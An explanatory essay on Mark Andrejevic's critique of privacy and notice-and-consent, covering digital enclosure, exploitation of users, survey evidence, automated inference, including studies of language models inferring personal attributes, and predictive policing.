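# Mark Andrejevic's critique of privacy as a framework for data power

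## What does Andrejevic object to in the privacy framework?

Mark Andrejevic is a media scholar who studies how companies monitor people through digital media and what they do with the data. Monash University in Australia lists him as a professor in its School of Media, Film, and Journalism. According to his curriculum vitae (2014), he finished a doctorate on surveillance and reality television in 2001 and published *Reality TV: The Work of Being Watched* (2004), *iSpy* (2007) and *Infoglut* (2013). He later published *Automated Media*. In much of this work, he argues that individual rights and consent, the usual tools for regulating commercial data collection, fail to address a large part of what is wrong with it.

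Those tools belong to information privacy, the idea that people should have a say over how data about them is collected and used, and the body of law built on that idea. The legal scholar Julie Cohen writes that this "information privacy law project" has also influenced philosophical theories of privacy. In commerce, the project mostly takes the form of notice and consent, the rule that a company may collect people's data once it has told them what it does and they have agreed.

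Suppose someone installs a weather app that asks for the phone's location and links to a privacy policy, and the person taps "Agree". Under notice and consent, the company may pass locations to advertisers if the privacy policy discloses this. It breaks the rule if the policy hides the practice or if the company continues sharing locations after the person refuses. A regulator applying the rule therefore checks what the policy disclosed and whether the person agreed.

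### The private road

Andrejevic's objection is about what such a regulator overlooks. Even an honest weather company decides alone that the forecast comes with tracking, and it keeps the records and any profit from them. In *Surveillance and Alienation in the Online Economy*, Andrejevic (2011) complains that debates about privacy have replaced a more direct argument over "who controls the information infrastructure and for what ends", a question that no individual can settle by tapping a button.

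Andrejevic opens the article with a thought experiment. A community learns of a new kind of road that will open up commerce, communication, politics and social life. It also hears that private companies could build and run the road more efficiently if they could set the terms of access. Those terms include tagging everyone who uses the road, recording everything they do there, and eventually using the records to manipulate them without their knowledge or consent. Andrejevic expects the community to worry about its privacy, but also about an arrangement that lets a company both set the terms and collect the gains, and perhaps to ask whether it could have the road some other way.

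Andrejevic says the internet developed on roughly these terms, but nobody presented the offer to the public so plainly. A network that began with public funding passed into private hands with little public deliberation, and people's enthusiasm for the new services counted as tacit consent.

The community in the story decides together, before the road is built and while a public road is still possible, whereas the user of the weather app decides alone whether to take or leave a service that already exists. The example depends mostly on this contrast. The secret manipulation matters less and confuses the issue, because it already violates notice and consent. If every driver had instead read and signed the terms, the complaint about consent would largely disappear, but the town would still have to ask whether it should have handed over the road.

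Andrejevic's objection does not require the manipulation to succeed. He allows that marketers' promises to predict and steer behaviour may be hype. But a society that funds its communication network through targeted advertising has made the network depend on those promises.

Platform owners can also change the terms after people have joined. Andrejevic's example is Facebook, where friends had to visit a user's page to see what was new until the company began pushing posts into their feeds. Users had done nothing differently, but engineers they would never meet had changed how far their posts travelled. According to Andrejevic, engineers make such changes to increase activity on the site and the data it yields.

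*Privacy, Exploitation, and the Digital Enclosure* (Andrejevic, 2009) discusses an application, marketed by the software company Appirio, that employers could ask staff to add to their Facebook pages. It searched the profiles of an employee's friends for likely customers and recruits, and suggested whom the employee might approach. A defender could reply on privacy grounds that the employee chose to install the software and that it can keep the employer from seeing the employee's personal information directly. Andrejevic argues that even if both are true, it is still disturbing that the employer has turned its employees' friendships into a commercial resource. A privacy lawyer might fairly answer that the friends never agreed to anything, but this would only add them to the people whose permission the employer needs.

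### What digital enclosure means

Andrejevic calls the arrangement behind these cases "digital enclosure", a privately controlled interactive space where everything people do generates a record and where people must submit to monitoring to enter. His main example in the 2009 essay is a plan for San Francisco that Google announced in the mid-2000s and never carried out.

Google and the internet provider EarthLink proposed to cover the city with free wireless access. The network's transmitters would locate each user to within a few blocks. In exchange for the free access, Google would use what it learned about users to sell advertising fitted to the time and place.

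Andrejevic imagines someone working on a laptop on a park bench at lunchtime and seeing a discount at the sandwich shop across the street. The network supplies the person's location, and Google's other services can add details from searches and emails. Searching for an author from a neighbourhood café brings up a sale of that author's books at the shop on the corner, and emailing a friend about a weekend in Las Vegas brings up a gambling guide.

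Google and EarthLink would jointly control the network, so they could make monitoring a condition of entry. Whenever people read, talked or shopped through the network, they would leave a record. Google would hold these records and could combine them, sort them and use them to sell advertising, while users saw only the advertisements. Buying a book inside the enclosure would also produce information about the purchase that the customer did not own, whereas paying cash in a bookshop leaves no such record.

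The San Francisco plan shows the terms a company intended to set for a whole city. The network was never built, so the plan is not evidence that residents would have accepted the bargain or that the advertisements would have sold much. Andrejevic treats the internet as the standard case of digital enclosure and the San Francisco plan as an attempt to extend the internet's business model to physical space.

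He has since applied the idea to many other activities. In a passage from *Infoglut*, which Carrigan (2024) quotes in *Is generative AI predicated on digital enclosure?*, he says that talk as casual as a chat in the pub once vanished as soon as people had spoken, but now sits on something like a searchable recording tape. *Meta-Surveillance in the Digital Enclosure* (Andrejevic, 2022) describes how more and more activity moves into "interactive digital environments that double as monitoring systems". Using a search engine, for example, leaves digital traces that using a library card catalogue did not. At Detroit's airport, a Delta flight board recognises the faces of registered travellers and can show a hundred of them their own flight details at the same time, without their needing any device.

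Engineers can build wireless networks that store no detailed information about their users, so monitoring is not inherent in the technology. Andrejevic objects to private owners who have a commercial reason to build networks that do store this information.

### The comparison with common land

Andrejevic took the word "enclosure" from James Boyle, a legal scholar who in 2003 described a "second enclosure movement" in intellectual property. Lawmakers had lengthened copyright terms and broadened patents, companies had used encryption to restrict access to works, and private owners were gaining control of ideas and information that anyone could once have used. Andrejevic extends the term from public knowledge to information about people and their behaviour, which companies bring under private control by recording it.

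In the first enclosure movement, English landowners fenced off common land that villagers had shared, and people who could no longer live off the land had to work for wages. Karl Marx called this kind of forcible separation of workers from their means of production "primitive accumulation". Afterwards employers needed less force, because people without land signed the contracts themselves. The comparison is useful to Andrejevic because the seizure comes first, and later only the voluntary agreements are visible.

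Land enclosure divided those who owned the means of production from those who had to sell their labour to use them. Andrejevic sees a similar division between companies that control interactive spaces and people who accept monitoring in order to use them. A mobile phone customer who signs a contract to pay for a service also enters, perhaps without noticing, a system that records whom they call and where they go.

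Andrejevic himself acknowledges a limit to the comparison between land enclosure and digital enclosure. Land enclosure seized an existing resource, while digital enclosure creates new private resources on which social and economic life comes to depend. He links this difference to the Marxist distinction between formal and real subsumption, two ways in which capitalism takes over work. Under formal subsumption, the work hardly changes at first. Farmers, for example, keep ploughing their fields, but now for wages. Under real subsumption, employers reorganise the work to suit their own needs. Commercial platforms fit real subsumption because they reshape how people communicate as well as taking over existing communication.

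This difference weakens the objection that companies took something people once shared. Villagers could complain that someone had taken their common pasture, but there was no common search engine for Google to take. The complaint against Google or Facebook therefore has to rest mainly on people's dependence on resources whose owners alone set the terms of access. Andrejevic uses bookshops to show how this dependence grows. Readers can still buy books offline, but if local bookshops close because they cannot compete with Amazon, readers will have to buy from a shop that monitors them.

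The difference is also weaker for the internet's infrastructure. In the 2011 article, Andrejevic describes the privatisation of that infrastructure as a form of enclosure of the digital commons. This is much closer to the enclosure of the villagers' pasture, because public money had paid for the early network. Most of the services that run on the network have no such public past.

In the 2022 article, Andrejevic also points out that data can exist in several copies, so people can keep their data in a way that a villager who loses a field cannot keep the land. People who post on a platform still have their posts and emails and think of them as their own, while the company holds and processes the same material out of their sight. They lose control over how it is used, which is easier to overlook than losing a field.

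### How far the claim reaches

Andrejevic's claim is narrower than the phrase "critique of privacy" might suggest. In the abstract of the 2009 essay, he proposes a "supplementary approach" to regulation that treats generating personal information as similar in important respects to productive labour. He argues that regulators need to ask who has the power to set "the terms of access" when people use commercial services to find information and communicate.

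The essay appeared in a 2009 issue of the Amsterdam Law Forum that was largely about privacy and surveillance. Andrejevic says he is not making a legal argument, but he wants to draw lawyers' attention to problems that privacy rules often leave out. He discusses only the commercial sector because, he argues, people already have well-developed ways of thinking about state surveillance.

Andrejevic objects to privacy narrowly understood, as a right that each person exercises through consumer choices. He thinks a regulator who holds this view cannot explain why people accept monitoring that troubles them. He also wants a theory of why people should worry when companies use data openly for targeted marketing, without any leak or abuse. Many privacy scholars do not hold the narrow view. Benjamin Goold's *Surveillance and the Political Value of Privacy* appeared in the same issue of the journal,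 and anyone who sees privacy as a political good already has some reason to ask about power.

Andrejevic adds to the privacy framework rather than rejecting it, and his wording on this point has changed little. In the abstract of *Surveillance in the Digital Enclosure* (2007), he supplements privacy-based critiques with questions about who owns and controls the data. In *The Future of Critique* (2016), Sylvia and Andrejevic discuss power as a framework for criticising surveillance "in addition to that of privacy". The 2022 article also keeps the privacy approach and adds to it.

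One passage in the 2011 article, however, gives a reason to doubt that supplementing the privacy framework is enough. Andrejevic suggests there that a "logic of deflection" may explain why privacy debates are both intense and frustrating, since people express worries about corporate power in the much narrower terms of privacy. If he is right, more debate about privacy could leave less room for debate about ownership. But he introduces this with "perhaps" and offers no study of how people argue about privacy, and the case for asking about ownership does not depend on this idea.

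That case rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that people agree to monitoring under pressure, because the owners of services they need for work and friendship make it a condition of use. Andrejevic's account of exploitation and alienation, two terms he takes from Marx, starts with this claim.

Andrejevic's other claim would hold even if everyone agreed freely. Marketers look for patterns across many people and do not much care which traits form them. Andrejevic imagines that people who floss three times a day turn out to be more likely to buy a certain brand of car or wine. A marketer who knows that someone flosses that often can then estimate how likely they are to buy the brand, without knowing their name. This is automated inference, in which a machine uses patterns in many people's data to estimate an undisclosed fact or future act. The flosser cannot prevent it by keeping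 quiet about cars, because the pattern came from other people's records. Andrejevic says in the 2016 interview that those who control the infrastructure "get to ask the questions".

Removing the pressure to accept monitoring may do nothing to stop companies from inferring things about people. If Facebook sold a version without tracking that everyone could afford, nobody would have to accept monitoring to keep in touch with friends. But companies could still find patterns in the data of people who stayed on the free version, and use those patterns to infer more about anyone they already knew a little about.

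## Why does he say that agreeing to be monitored is not a free choice?

Defenders of commercial monitoring point out that nobody has to sign up. Facebook and Gmail offer a service, people pay for it with their data instead of money, and anyone who dislikes the price can stay away. On this view there is no exploitation, because exploitation requires coercion. In the 2009 essay, Andrejevic agrees that exploitation requires coercion but denies that the exchange is free. His argument has four premises:

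1. People increasingly need commercial platforms for work and social life.
2. The companies that own the platforms set the terms of access, and the terms include monitoring.
3. People who accept these terms resemble workers who sign a wage contract because they have no other livelihood.
4. The resulting data is valuable to the companies, which also use it to influence the people who produced it.

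He concludes that companies can exploit their users even when every user has agreed.

Andrejevic argues this mainly by comparison with wage labour. According to Marx, an employer can pay the full market price for a day's work and still exploit the worker, because the work produces more value than the wage costs. Andrejevic follows the philosopher Nancy Holmstrom's reading of Marx. She writes that workers who own nothing else they could live on "do not need to be forced to work by chains and laws". Like the villagers who had lost their common land, they sign the contract themselves. Andrejevic thinks digital enclosure puts users in a similar position.

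### Coercion and loss of control

Andrejevic takes two conditions of exploitation from Marx and Holmstrom. The first is some coercion, even if it "lurks only in the background conditions" of a free exchange. The second is alienation, Marx's term for people losing control of their own creative or productive activity, so that it comes back to them as "an alien force". The media scholar Jill Walker Rettberg, in *are we estranged from our own social media*, quotes both conditions from a chapter Andrejevic published in 2011.

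Andrejevic argues that people can be alienated even on a site they enjoy using. He distinguishes what users make on purpose from the data that the site records about them. Someone who posts a holiday video chooses the video and recognises it as their own. The company records when they posted it, where they were and who watched. That record is also a product of their activity, but they cannot see it or decide what happens to it. A company may later use it to decide whether to give them a loan, or to show them an advertisement when they are likely to give in, and they will have almost no way of finding out why.

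Under these two conditions, Andrejevic says, a company does not exploit people merely by benefiting from information about them. In his lecture slides, *The Uses of Exploitation*, he adds that collaboration is not exploitation, and neither is a mere lack of payment. Paying users for their data would therefore not answer his complaint, just as paying wages does not answer Marx's.

### Appirio and the employee's friends

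Andrejevic's clearest example is Appirio's Facebook application, which searched the profiles of employees' friends for likely customers and recruits. In its press release, Appirio promised to enlarge an employer's "virtual account team" by "leveraging relationships that employees might already have". Employees could see whether a friend had become a sales lead, bought a product or attended an event, then contact the friend and help their employer's profits, and "maybe even their own bonus!" The software also connected to the employer's customer database, where managers could track leads and measure a campaign's success.

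Andrejevic finds both conditions here. The employer who asks staff to install the software also has power over their jobs, so Andrejevic regards the request as a demand for free labour. Employees also lose some control over their friendships, which become a productive resource for the employer, much like their training or skills.

An employer can follow a strict privacy rule and still get unpaid work from its employees. Suppose it explains in plain language that its software suggests employees' friends as customers, every employee and friend agrees, and no manager looks at a profile. If an employee writes to an old classmate about the firm's product one Sunday evening because the software suggested him, nobody has misused any information, but she has done unpaid sales work in her free time at the request of someone who can dismiss her. A rule on working hours, or a ban on such requests, would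 help her more than a clearer privacy notice. Andrejevic argues that societies which recognise the unequal power of employers and employees need laws against this kind of unpaid use of social networks.

A legislator could instead write a privacy law that does not treat consent given to an employer as free. This would also protect the employee, but only because the legislator had considered the employer's power over her, as Andrejevic recommends.

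He also expects the reply that employees enjoy social networking and would do it anyway. He answers that once employers use these networks to find customers and recruits, it becomes hard to tell socialising from work. This is plausible, but his evidence for the example is a press release, which shows what Appirio hoped to sell. He does not describe any employee who used the software or felt unable to refuse it. Such evidence would be needed to answer Rettberg's question about when employees would begin to feel that they had to use their friends to keep their jobs.

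### How far the comparison with wage labour holds

Appirio is an easy case for Andrejevic because employers already have power over their staff. Facebook, by contrast, cannot dismiss its users. In his slides, Andrejevic asks whether the example is "generalizable", and quotes an employer who called social networking sites a basic communication tool for probably more than half of its workforce. The abstract of the 2009 essay describes access to commercial platforms as "an increasingly important workplace asset". If people need a platform to earn a living, its owner has power over them similar to an employer's.

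In the 2011 article, Andrejevic is more careful about how far this has gone. He says the familiar critique of exploitation applies if people need social networks to earn their living, employers require them to build and use such networks, and private companies control access. He presents this as a near-future possibility. The argument is therefore stronger for a freelancer who finds all her clients through LinkedIn than for a pensioner who looks at photographs of his grandchildren on Facebook.

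The comparison with wage labour fits the pensioner poorly in two ways. A labourer without land who turns down a job may go hungry, whereas a pensioner who leaves Facebook misses some photographs. Andrejevic admits that nobody needs Facebook or Gmail to survive, though he adds "(yet?)", and that many users are affluent people doing something optional. The labourer also gives up hours he would have spent differently, while the pensioner would have looked at the photographs anyway. Andrejevic concedes that posts and videos may not be surplus labour, meaning work beyond what people would do to meet their own needs and desires. Without it, he says, coercion is harder to establish, and critics who cannot show that users are coerced and alienated have only a "somewhat thinner" idea of exploitation.

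This concession applies to what people make on purpose. Andrejevic thinks the case is clearer for data that companies record in the background, because users have little choice about producing it and little say in how it is used. This is a good argument that users are alienated, but a weaker one that they are coerced, because coercion still depends on how badly they need the service.

### Do people who enjoy it count as exploited?

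Nancy Baym and Robert Burnett studied fans of independent Swedish music who promoted bands without pay. The fans said they enjoyed spreading music they loved, and Baym and Burnett were reluctant to treat this pleasure as evidence of exploitation. They argued that calling the fans exploited would ignore how much rewards other than money matter to people's well-being.

Andrejevic replies that people can enjoy work in which they are exploited. A carpenter can love carpentry and still work for an employer who keeps most of what the work earns. Criticising the employer does not insult the carpenter's craft or deny that the carpenter enjoys it. He accuses his opponents of confusing structural conditions with individual feelings, and warns that people have long used workers' contentment to defend exploitation.

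This answers the point about pleasure, but not the related objection that fans can stop. The carpenter needs the job, but if fans lose only a hobby when they quit, the comparison fails because, as Andrejevic concedes, nobody is coercing them.

Seven media scholars also discussed users' feelings in a published debate on digital labour, Andrejevic, Banks and colleagues (2014), in *Participations*. John Banks had found in his research on the video-game industry that developers and players sometimes accept a practice and later call a very similar one unfair or exploitative, and he wanted to know what changes their minds. John Edward Campbell proposed calling exploitation "abstract" when people add to a company's wealth without knowing it and without any material effect on their own lives. He said it becomes concrete when it does affect them, for example when a company uses their data to decide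 what opportunities to offer them. Andrejevic liked the distinction and said that researchers should ask how and when abstract exploitation becomes concrete, though it may never do so for the pensioner on Facebook.

### Is exploitation the right word?

The sharpest criticism came from the media scholar David Hesmondhalgh in 2010. In *User-generated content, free labour and the cultural industries*, he calls the usual pairing of free online labour with exploitation "unconvincing and rather incoherent". He wants critics to use the word precisely, and takes his standard from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who gives three requirements for exploitation in Marx's sense:

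- One class is well off because another class is materially deprived.
- This depends on excluding the deprived class from important productive resources, especially property.
- The better-off class appropriates the labour of the deprived class.

Facebook's owners might meet the exclusion and appropriation requirements, at least if using a platform counts as labour. It is much harder to argue that they are rich because their users are poor, since advertisers generally prefer users with money to spend.

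Hesmondhalgh also compares unpaid online activity with amateur football coaching. Volunteers train children, some of whom professional clubs later recruit, so the football industry profits from their work, yet hardly anyone thinks paying them is a political priority. Payment might even spoil something that people do for its own sake. He thinks the same of people who upload photographs to Facebook, and would rather critics challenged platforms that claim ownership of what users post. He cites media internships as a serious case of unpaid labour because they lower wages and favour young people whose families can support them.

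Andrejevic could accept most of this. He does not think that benefiting from someone's activity is enough to exploit them, so he has no reason to call the coach exploited. He would object if a company owned every pitch, recorded everything the coaches and children did there, and used the records to influence them. The football comparison is therefore an objection to demands that people be paid for their posts, which Andrejevic does not make.

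Hesmondhalgh's direct criticism of Andrejevic is harder to answer. In an essay about YouTube, Andrejevic suggested that coercion works indirectly. People who have little control over their work look for it in online creativity, and companies profit from what they do there. Hesmondhalgh finds the idea stimulating but says that Andrejevic never explains how this indirect coercion works. People respond to dull jobs in many ways, and they made music and told stories long before they had employers. In his view, Andrejevic's analysis is really about freedom and ideology.

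In the 2014 forum, Andrejevic quotes Hesmondhalgh's paraphrase of Wright's requirements and asks, "But what about the coercion and the immiseration?" On coercion, he refers to Christian Fuchs and others who argue that insecure workers depend on social networks. On immiseration, he suggests that critics might widen the idea to include the use of people's data against them in areas such as policing and health care. He worries that this could trivialise sweatshops, but decides that it need not, because people are alienated in both cases. In a factory or on a platform, their own activity comes back to them in a form they do not recognise and serves someone else's interests.

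This reply changes Wright's definition instead of satisfying it. Andrejevic is entitled to do so, and Holmstrom's reading of Marx gives him some support, but he then has to base his argument on control. A reader who thinks users are neither poor nor coerced could still agree that they should have more say over what companies do with records of their lives, without seeing a need for the word "exploitation".

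### Who made the data?

Adam Arvidsson, who studies brands and consumer culture, raises a different problem for the labour analogy. He suggests that companies find and extract the data, much as a mining company extracts ore, and that users do not create it. If so, users have little basis for complaining that someone has taken the product of their labour.

Andrejevic replies by asking what entitles the company to claim the data. He detects an assumption from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people come to own natural resources by working on them. On this view, the data belongs to companies because they build the tools that capture and analyse it. But they can capture it only because they already own the network or the applications, and Andrejevic questions this prior ownership. He also points out that, unlike ore, the data describes people, and companies use it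 to sort and influence them.

That difference is important, but it moves the argument away from labour. A patient does not produce an X-ray in any ordinary sense, but still has a strong interest in what a hospital does with it. If people deserve a say because the data is about them and affects them, Andrejevic no longer has to show that they worked to make it. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar later developed a structural account of exploitation that also looks beyond individual exchanges.

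### People who object and still click "Agree"

People tell pollsters that tracking worries them but keep using the sites that track them. Researchers call this the "privacy paradox", and some commentators infer that people do not really mind being tracked. In the 2009 essay, Andrejevic says that it is no more mysterious than people criticising their working conditions and staying in the job. Users want the service, and monitoring comes with it. Their behaviour shows approval only if they know what they are giving up and the market offers them meaningful alternatives.

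He later collected evidence of his own. *The Big Data Divide* (Andrejevic, 2014) reports a telephone survey of 1,106 adults across Australia, conducted between 17 November and 14 December 2011. In the survey, 59% said that online companies gather too much personal information, 56% opposed advertising based on tracking, and 73% said they needed to know more about what companies do with the information. Support for new laws was higher, with 96% in favour of making companies delete a person's data on request. Andrejevic gives the support for a do-not-track law as 95% in one passage and 92% in another. The 95% may be a slip, since he reports the same figure for a law requiring companies to notify people when they collect data. The questions about new laws did not mention any cost, such as having to pay for sites that are now free, so the answers probably overstate how much people would give up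 for these protections.

The survey shows that many people disliked tracking, but the evidence on why they put up with it comes from 27 interviews and three focus groups. In one group of seven, a participant described the collection of personal information as "powerless", and several others had written the same word in their notes. A woman of 29 said of privacy policies, "I just click agree, because what else can I do?" She added that Facebook was useful for her career and that she could live without it. Another woman objected less to others knowing things about her than to "being forced or bribed" to share them.

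These remarks fit Andrejevic's account of background coercion well, but they come from a narrow group. The interviewees were 19 women and 8 men aged 19 to 37, and the focus groups consisted of 16 women and 6 men aged 20 to 31. Researchers recruited them in public places in Melbourne, Sydney and Brisbane, and screened the interviewees to include only experienced internet users. Andrejevic acknowledged that the samples were young and mostly female, and planned to correct this in later interviews. Older people, or people who had avoided Facebook, might have spoken differently.

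Participants were also vague about harm. When interviewers pressed them, they mentioned identity theft, fraud and a dislike of targeted advertising, without much confidence. Andrejevic suggests, though he calls this speculative, that people are vague because nobody can foresee what data mining will reveal about them. A sceptic could instead conclude that little was at stake.

Larger American surveys also found a sense of powerlessness. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 internet users to test whether people knowingly trade their data for benefits. Of these, 91% disagreed that a discount is a fair exchange for collecting information "without my knowing". Respondents may have objected to the secrecy rather than the trade, so the result is less decisive than it looks.

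The researchers' work on resignation bears more directly on Andrejevic's claim. Joseph Turow defines resignation as the belief that control is out of one's hands and that trying to change this is pointless. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports that the share of Americans resigned in this sense rose from 58% in 2015 to 74% in the team's later study. That study, *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), concludes that Americans cannot give meaningful consent because they say they neither understand what companies do with their data nor have the power to control it.

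The newest comparable survey is the *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026), from Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. The Social Research Centre, which had also managed Andrejevic's survey, questioned 1,504 people for it in March 2026. Of these, 78% said they had very little or no control over how organisations collect and use their information, and 68% said consent rarely or never feels like a genuine choice. Among people who had a privacy concern and did not complain, 56% thought complaining would make no difference. The regulator writes of "power and information asymmetries not addressed by notice and consent alone", which is close to Andrejevic's position.

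The figures do not show how opinion has changed since 2011, because the questions in the two surveys were different. Survey methods have also changed, as the OAIC used only telephone interviews until 2013.

One result from 2026 comes close to testing whether people accept monitoring because they depend on the service. Fifty-two percent of respondents said they accept sharing their information because they might otherwise miss out on essential services or opportunities. This supports Andrejevic, but nearly half did not give this answer, and "essential services" may have made people think of banks and doctors more than of Facebook.

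Surveys cannot establish exploitation as Andrejevic defines it. He holds that people can enjoy an arrangement that exploits them, so he cannot treat their frustration as proof of exploitation. But the surveys are evidence against the claim that people click "Agree" because they are content with the bargain.

They also offer some support to defenders of notice and consent. In the 2026 survey, 92% said that data collection can be acceptable under certain conditions, and 68% named consent or the chance to opt in as one of them. Many of the people who find consent meaningless apparently want companies to make it meaningful. But a company could do that and still own the platform and set most of the other terms.

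## Why would limits on data collection not be enough?

In *The Big Data Divide*, Andrejevic argues that data mining makes informed consent "largely meaningless". Companies mine data to find patterns that nobody expected, so they cannot list in advance everything the data will turn out to be good for. He argues that customers therefore could not know what they were agreeing to, even if a company gave them a short, honest notice and a real alternative if they refused.

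His main example is a finding that people who applied for jobs online with a browser they had installed themselves, such as Firefox or Chrome, did better at work and changed jobs less often than people who used the browser that came with their computer. An employer who acts on this finding may turn someone down for using Internet Explorer. The applicant may have known that a website can detect which browser she uses, and may not have minded, but she had no reason to think it would affect whether she got the job.

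The finding came from Evolv, a data-mining company that specialised in recruitment. Andrejevic names no employer who rejected anyone because of it, but it shows the kind of pattern such a company looks for. Perhaps people who install a browser take more initiative, but the employer does not need an explanation. Andrejevic compares the finding to one by Republican consultants in the United States, who noticed in the early 1970s that owners of Mercury cars were especially likely to vote Republican. Most people can imagine why a car might go with a political preference, but they could not imagine every pattern that a computer might find among thousands of facts about millions of people.

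A defender of consent could reply that the company should ask again before using a pattern it has found. This would help the applicant with the unusual browser, who could object to an employer judging her by it. It would help less where a program combines thousands of details into one score, because there is no single pattern to ask about. People would also face many more requests, and they already click "Agree" without reading.

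### Why having your own data is not enough

Andrejevic uses the term "big data divide" for the gap between those who can collect and mine large datasets and those affected by the resulting decisions. His main concern is social sorting, the use of data to place people in categories that affect their access to jobs, credit, insurance or services. These categories rest on probabilities. One commentator he quotes could not say what a single shopper would do, but claimed 90% accuracy for a shopper who looks exactly like a million others. Andrejevic points out that this distinction is little comfort to someone who has lost a job or a loan because of a prediction.

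Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, proposed in 2012 that people should be able to get back the data that social networks, phones and fitness devices hold about them. Their own computers could then combine it and help them run their lives. Andrejevic considers the proposal reasonable but thinks it would leave most of the divide in place. A computer with only one person's reading history can suggest more of the same, whereas a news service can compare that person with other readers and suggest what similar readers liked. Even if people received everyone's data, they would lack the storage and processing power to use it. If they later acquired that power, he expects richer organisations would have moved on to even larger datasets.

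Suppose a supermarket asks members of its loyalty scheme whether they smoke, and 200 of the 1,000 who answer say they do. The supermarket notices that 100 of the 1,000 buy a lot of chewing gum and instant coffee late in the evening, and that 70 of these 100 smoke. Ruth, another member, leaves the question blank but shops in the same way. The supermarket can now estimate her chance of smoking at 70%, instead of the 20% it would otherwise have guessed.

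If a life insurer buys this estimate, Ruth may pay more because of what 100 strangers disclosed. She may not smoke, since 30 of the 100 do not. A copy of her own data would show the gum and the coffee, but not the pattern that connects them with smoking.

### How well can machines infer what people withhold?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can infer facts about a writer from ordinary text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a common way to test this. Researchers take texts by people whose age, location or other attributes they have on record, ask a model to infer those attributes, and measure how often it is right. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) runs a similar test before and after removing revealing details, and instructs the model to use content, context and style as well as explicit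 identifiers.

The best-known measurement comes from *Beyond Memorization* (2024), in which Staab, Vero and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and place of birth. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using people. At that error rate, a company that guessed one attribute for a million people would be wrong about 150,000 of them.

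Human readers worked out the "correct" answers from the users' online activity, so the figure measures how well the model matched careful readers, who might also have been wrong. It also averages eight attributes, some much easier to guess than others. A random guess gets a person's sex right about half the time, but almost never their occupation. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that researchers still lack real-world datasets for this kind of inference, so nobody has a reliable error rate for its everyday use.

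These tests support Andrejevic's claim that withholding a fact does little to protect it. They give less support to his claim about patterns nobody could foresee, because a person can understand how a remark about a local tram line reveals their home city. They also complicate his idea of a big data divide, because in 2014 he expected only a few to keep the power to draw such inferences, but anyone with a chatbot can now try it on a stranger's posts. The owner of a large platform can still do it to millions of people at once, using records they never made public.

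### Would limits on everyone work?

The supermarket could score Ruth only because it had other people's answers and a record of her shopping. If a law had stopped it from asking anyone about smoking, it would have had no pattern of its own to apply. A critic can therefore say that Andrejevic has given a good argument for stricter limits on collection, especially since he says that data miners want as large and varied a database as possible to find surprising correlations.

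The critic is right about limits that bind everyone, but limits that each person chooses are much less effective. Suppose half of the 1,000 members had refused to answer, and they were much like the other half. The supermarket would still have 500 answers, including about 50 from people with Ruth's shopping pattern. About 35 of those people would smoke, so it would still put her chance of smoking at 70%. If only ten members had answered, it could expect just one person with her pattern and could conclude almost nothing. An opt-out protects Ruth from this kind of inference only if nearly everyone else uses it too, or if it also covers her shopping records.

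A ban on asking about smoking would also have gaps. The supermarket could buy the pattern from another company or take it from a published study, then apply it to Ruth's purchases. A language model that had already learned such patterns from text would keep them after the ban began. Legislators could limit purchase records too, but shops need some of them for refunds and deliveries.

Strict limits would also prevent some useful predictions. Andrejevic accepts that predictions are desirable when they trigger medical treatment just in time to avoid complications. He then imagines a private health insurer that mines its clients' data to cancel their cover just before expensive treatment begins. A hospital and an insurer might need much the same data for these purposes, so a rule on collection would have to allow both or stop both, while a rule on use could allow the treatment and forbid the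 cancellation.

### From the sensor society to preemption

Limits on everyone would also meet resistance, because many organisations have come to want data about everything. In *Detection Devices*, a 2014 Live Science article, Andrejevic and the legal scholar Mark Burdon called this a "sensor society", a society that demands the collection, storage and later use of all the data its sensors produce. Phones, cars and game consoles record people who are busy with something else, and some carpets can predict when a person is likely to fall. Notice and consent relies on people deciding to hand over information, but they make no such decision when they walk across a carpet.

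In *Automating Surveillance* and the book *Automated Media*, both from 2019, Andrejevic argues that organisations increasingly use the data they collect for preemption instead of deterrence or explanation. Preemption means acting on a predicted event before it happens.

Older forms of surveillance often relied on deterrence. In the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed, inmates can always see the guard tower but never know whether anyone is watching, so they behave in case someone is. Andrejevic (2017), in *To Preempt a Thief*, describes a police car with only a uniformed mannequin inside, which slows traffic for a while. The mannequin works only if drivers see it. Preemption can work on people who don't know that anyone is recording them, so an organisation that relies on it has less reason to tell them.

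His main case is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records and other data to predict where crime will happen, and officers are sent there. In Santa Cruz, California, an early user of the PredPol program, officers patrolling a car park on PredPol's list arrested two women. One news report that Andrejevic quotes says the women were trying to break into cars. *From pre-emption to slowness* (Andrejevic, Dencik and Trere, 2020) describes them as "peering into cars" and says they were arrested for outstanding warrants and drug possession. Nobody can know whether they would have stolen anything if they had not been arrested.

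PredPol's researchers claimed that patrols guided by their model reduced crime in Los Angeles by 4.3 crimes a week in the areas they studied, or 7.4%, compared with two a week when people chose where to patrol. They measured this against the number of crimes the police would have expected without the patrols, which is itself a prediction. Andrejevic's objection would stand even if the figures were right, because a city that spends its money on catching thieves at the right moment may stop asking why people steal. He points out that US federal funding moved from community crime prevention towards police equipment and training after 2001.

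Andrejevic uses the term "operationalism" for using data to act rather than to describe. For example, Amazon's patent for "anticipatory shipping" covers a method for starting to deliver goods before the customer has clicked "buy". Amazon would use the prediction to send a parcel, while a market researcher might use it to write a report about shoppers.

Environmentality, a term Andrejevic takes from Michel Foucault, means steering people by changing their surroundings. A speed camera relies on drivers slowing down for fear of a fine. A network of self-driving cars could keep to the limit whatever the passengers wanted. This would save lives, and Andrejevic does not deny such benefits. But whoever ran the network would decide how everyone travelled, and passengers would be unable to disobey.

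Framelessness is the aim of capturing everything, without deciding in advance which information is relevant. A former chief technical officer of the CIA described the goal as "collecting everything and holding onto it forever". This aim follows from the search for unexpected patterns. For example, an employer who had first decided which facts mattered for a job would never have recorded which browser the applicant used.

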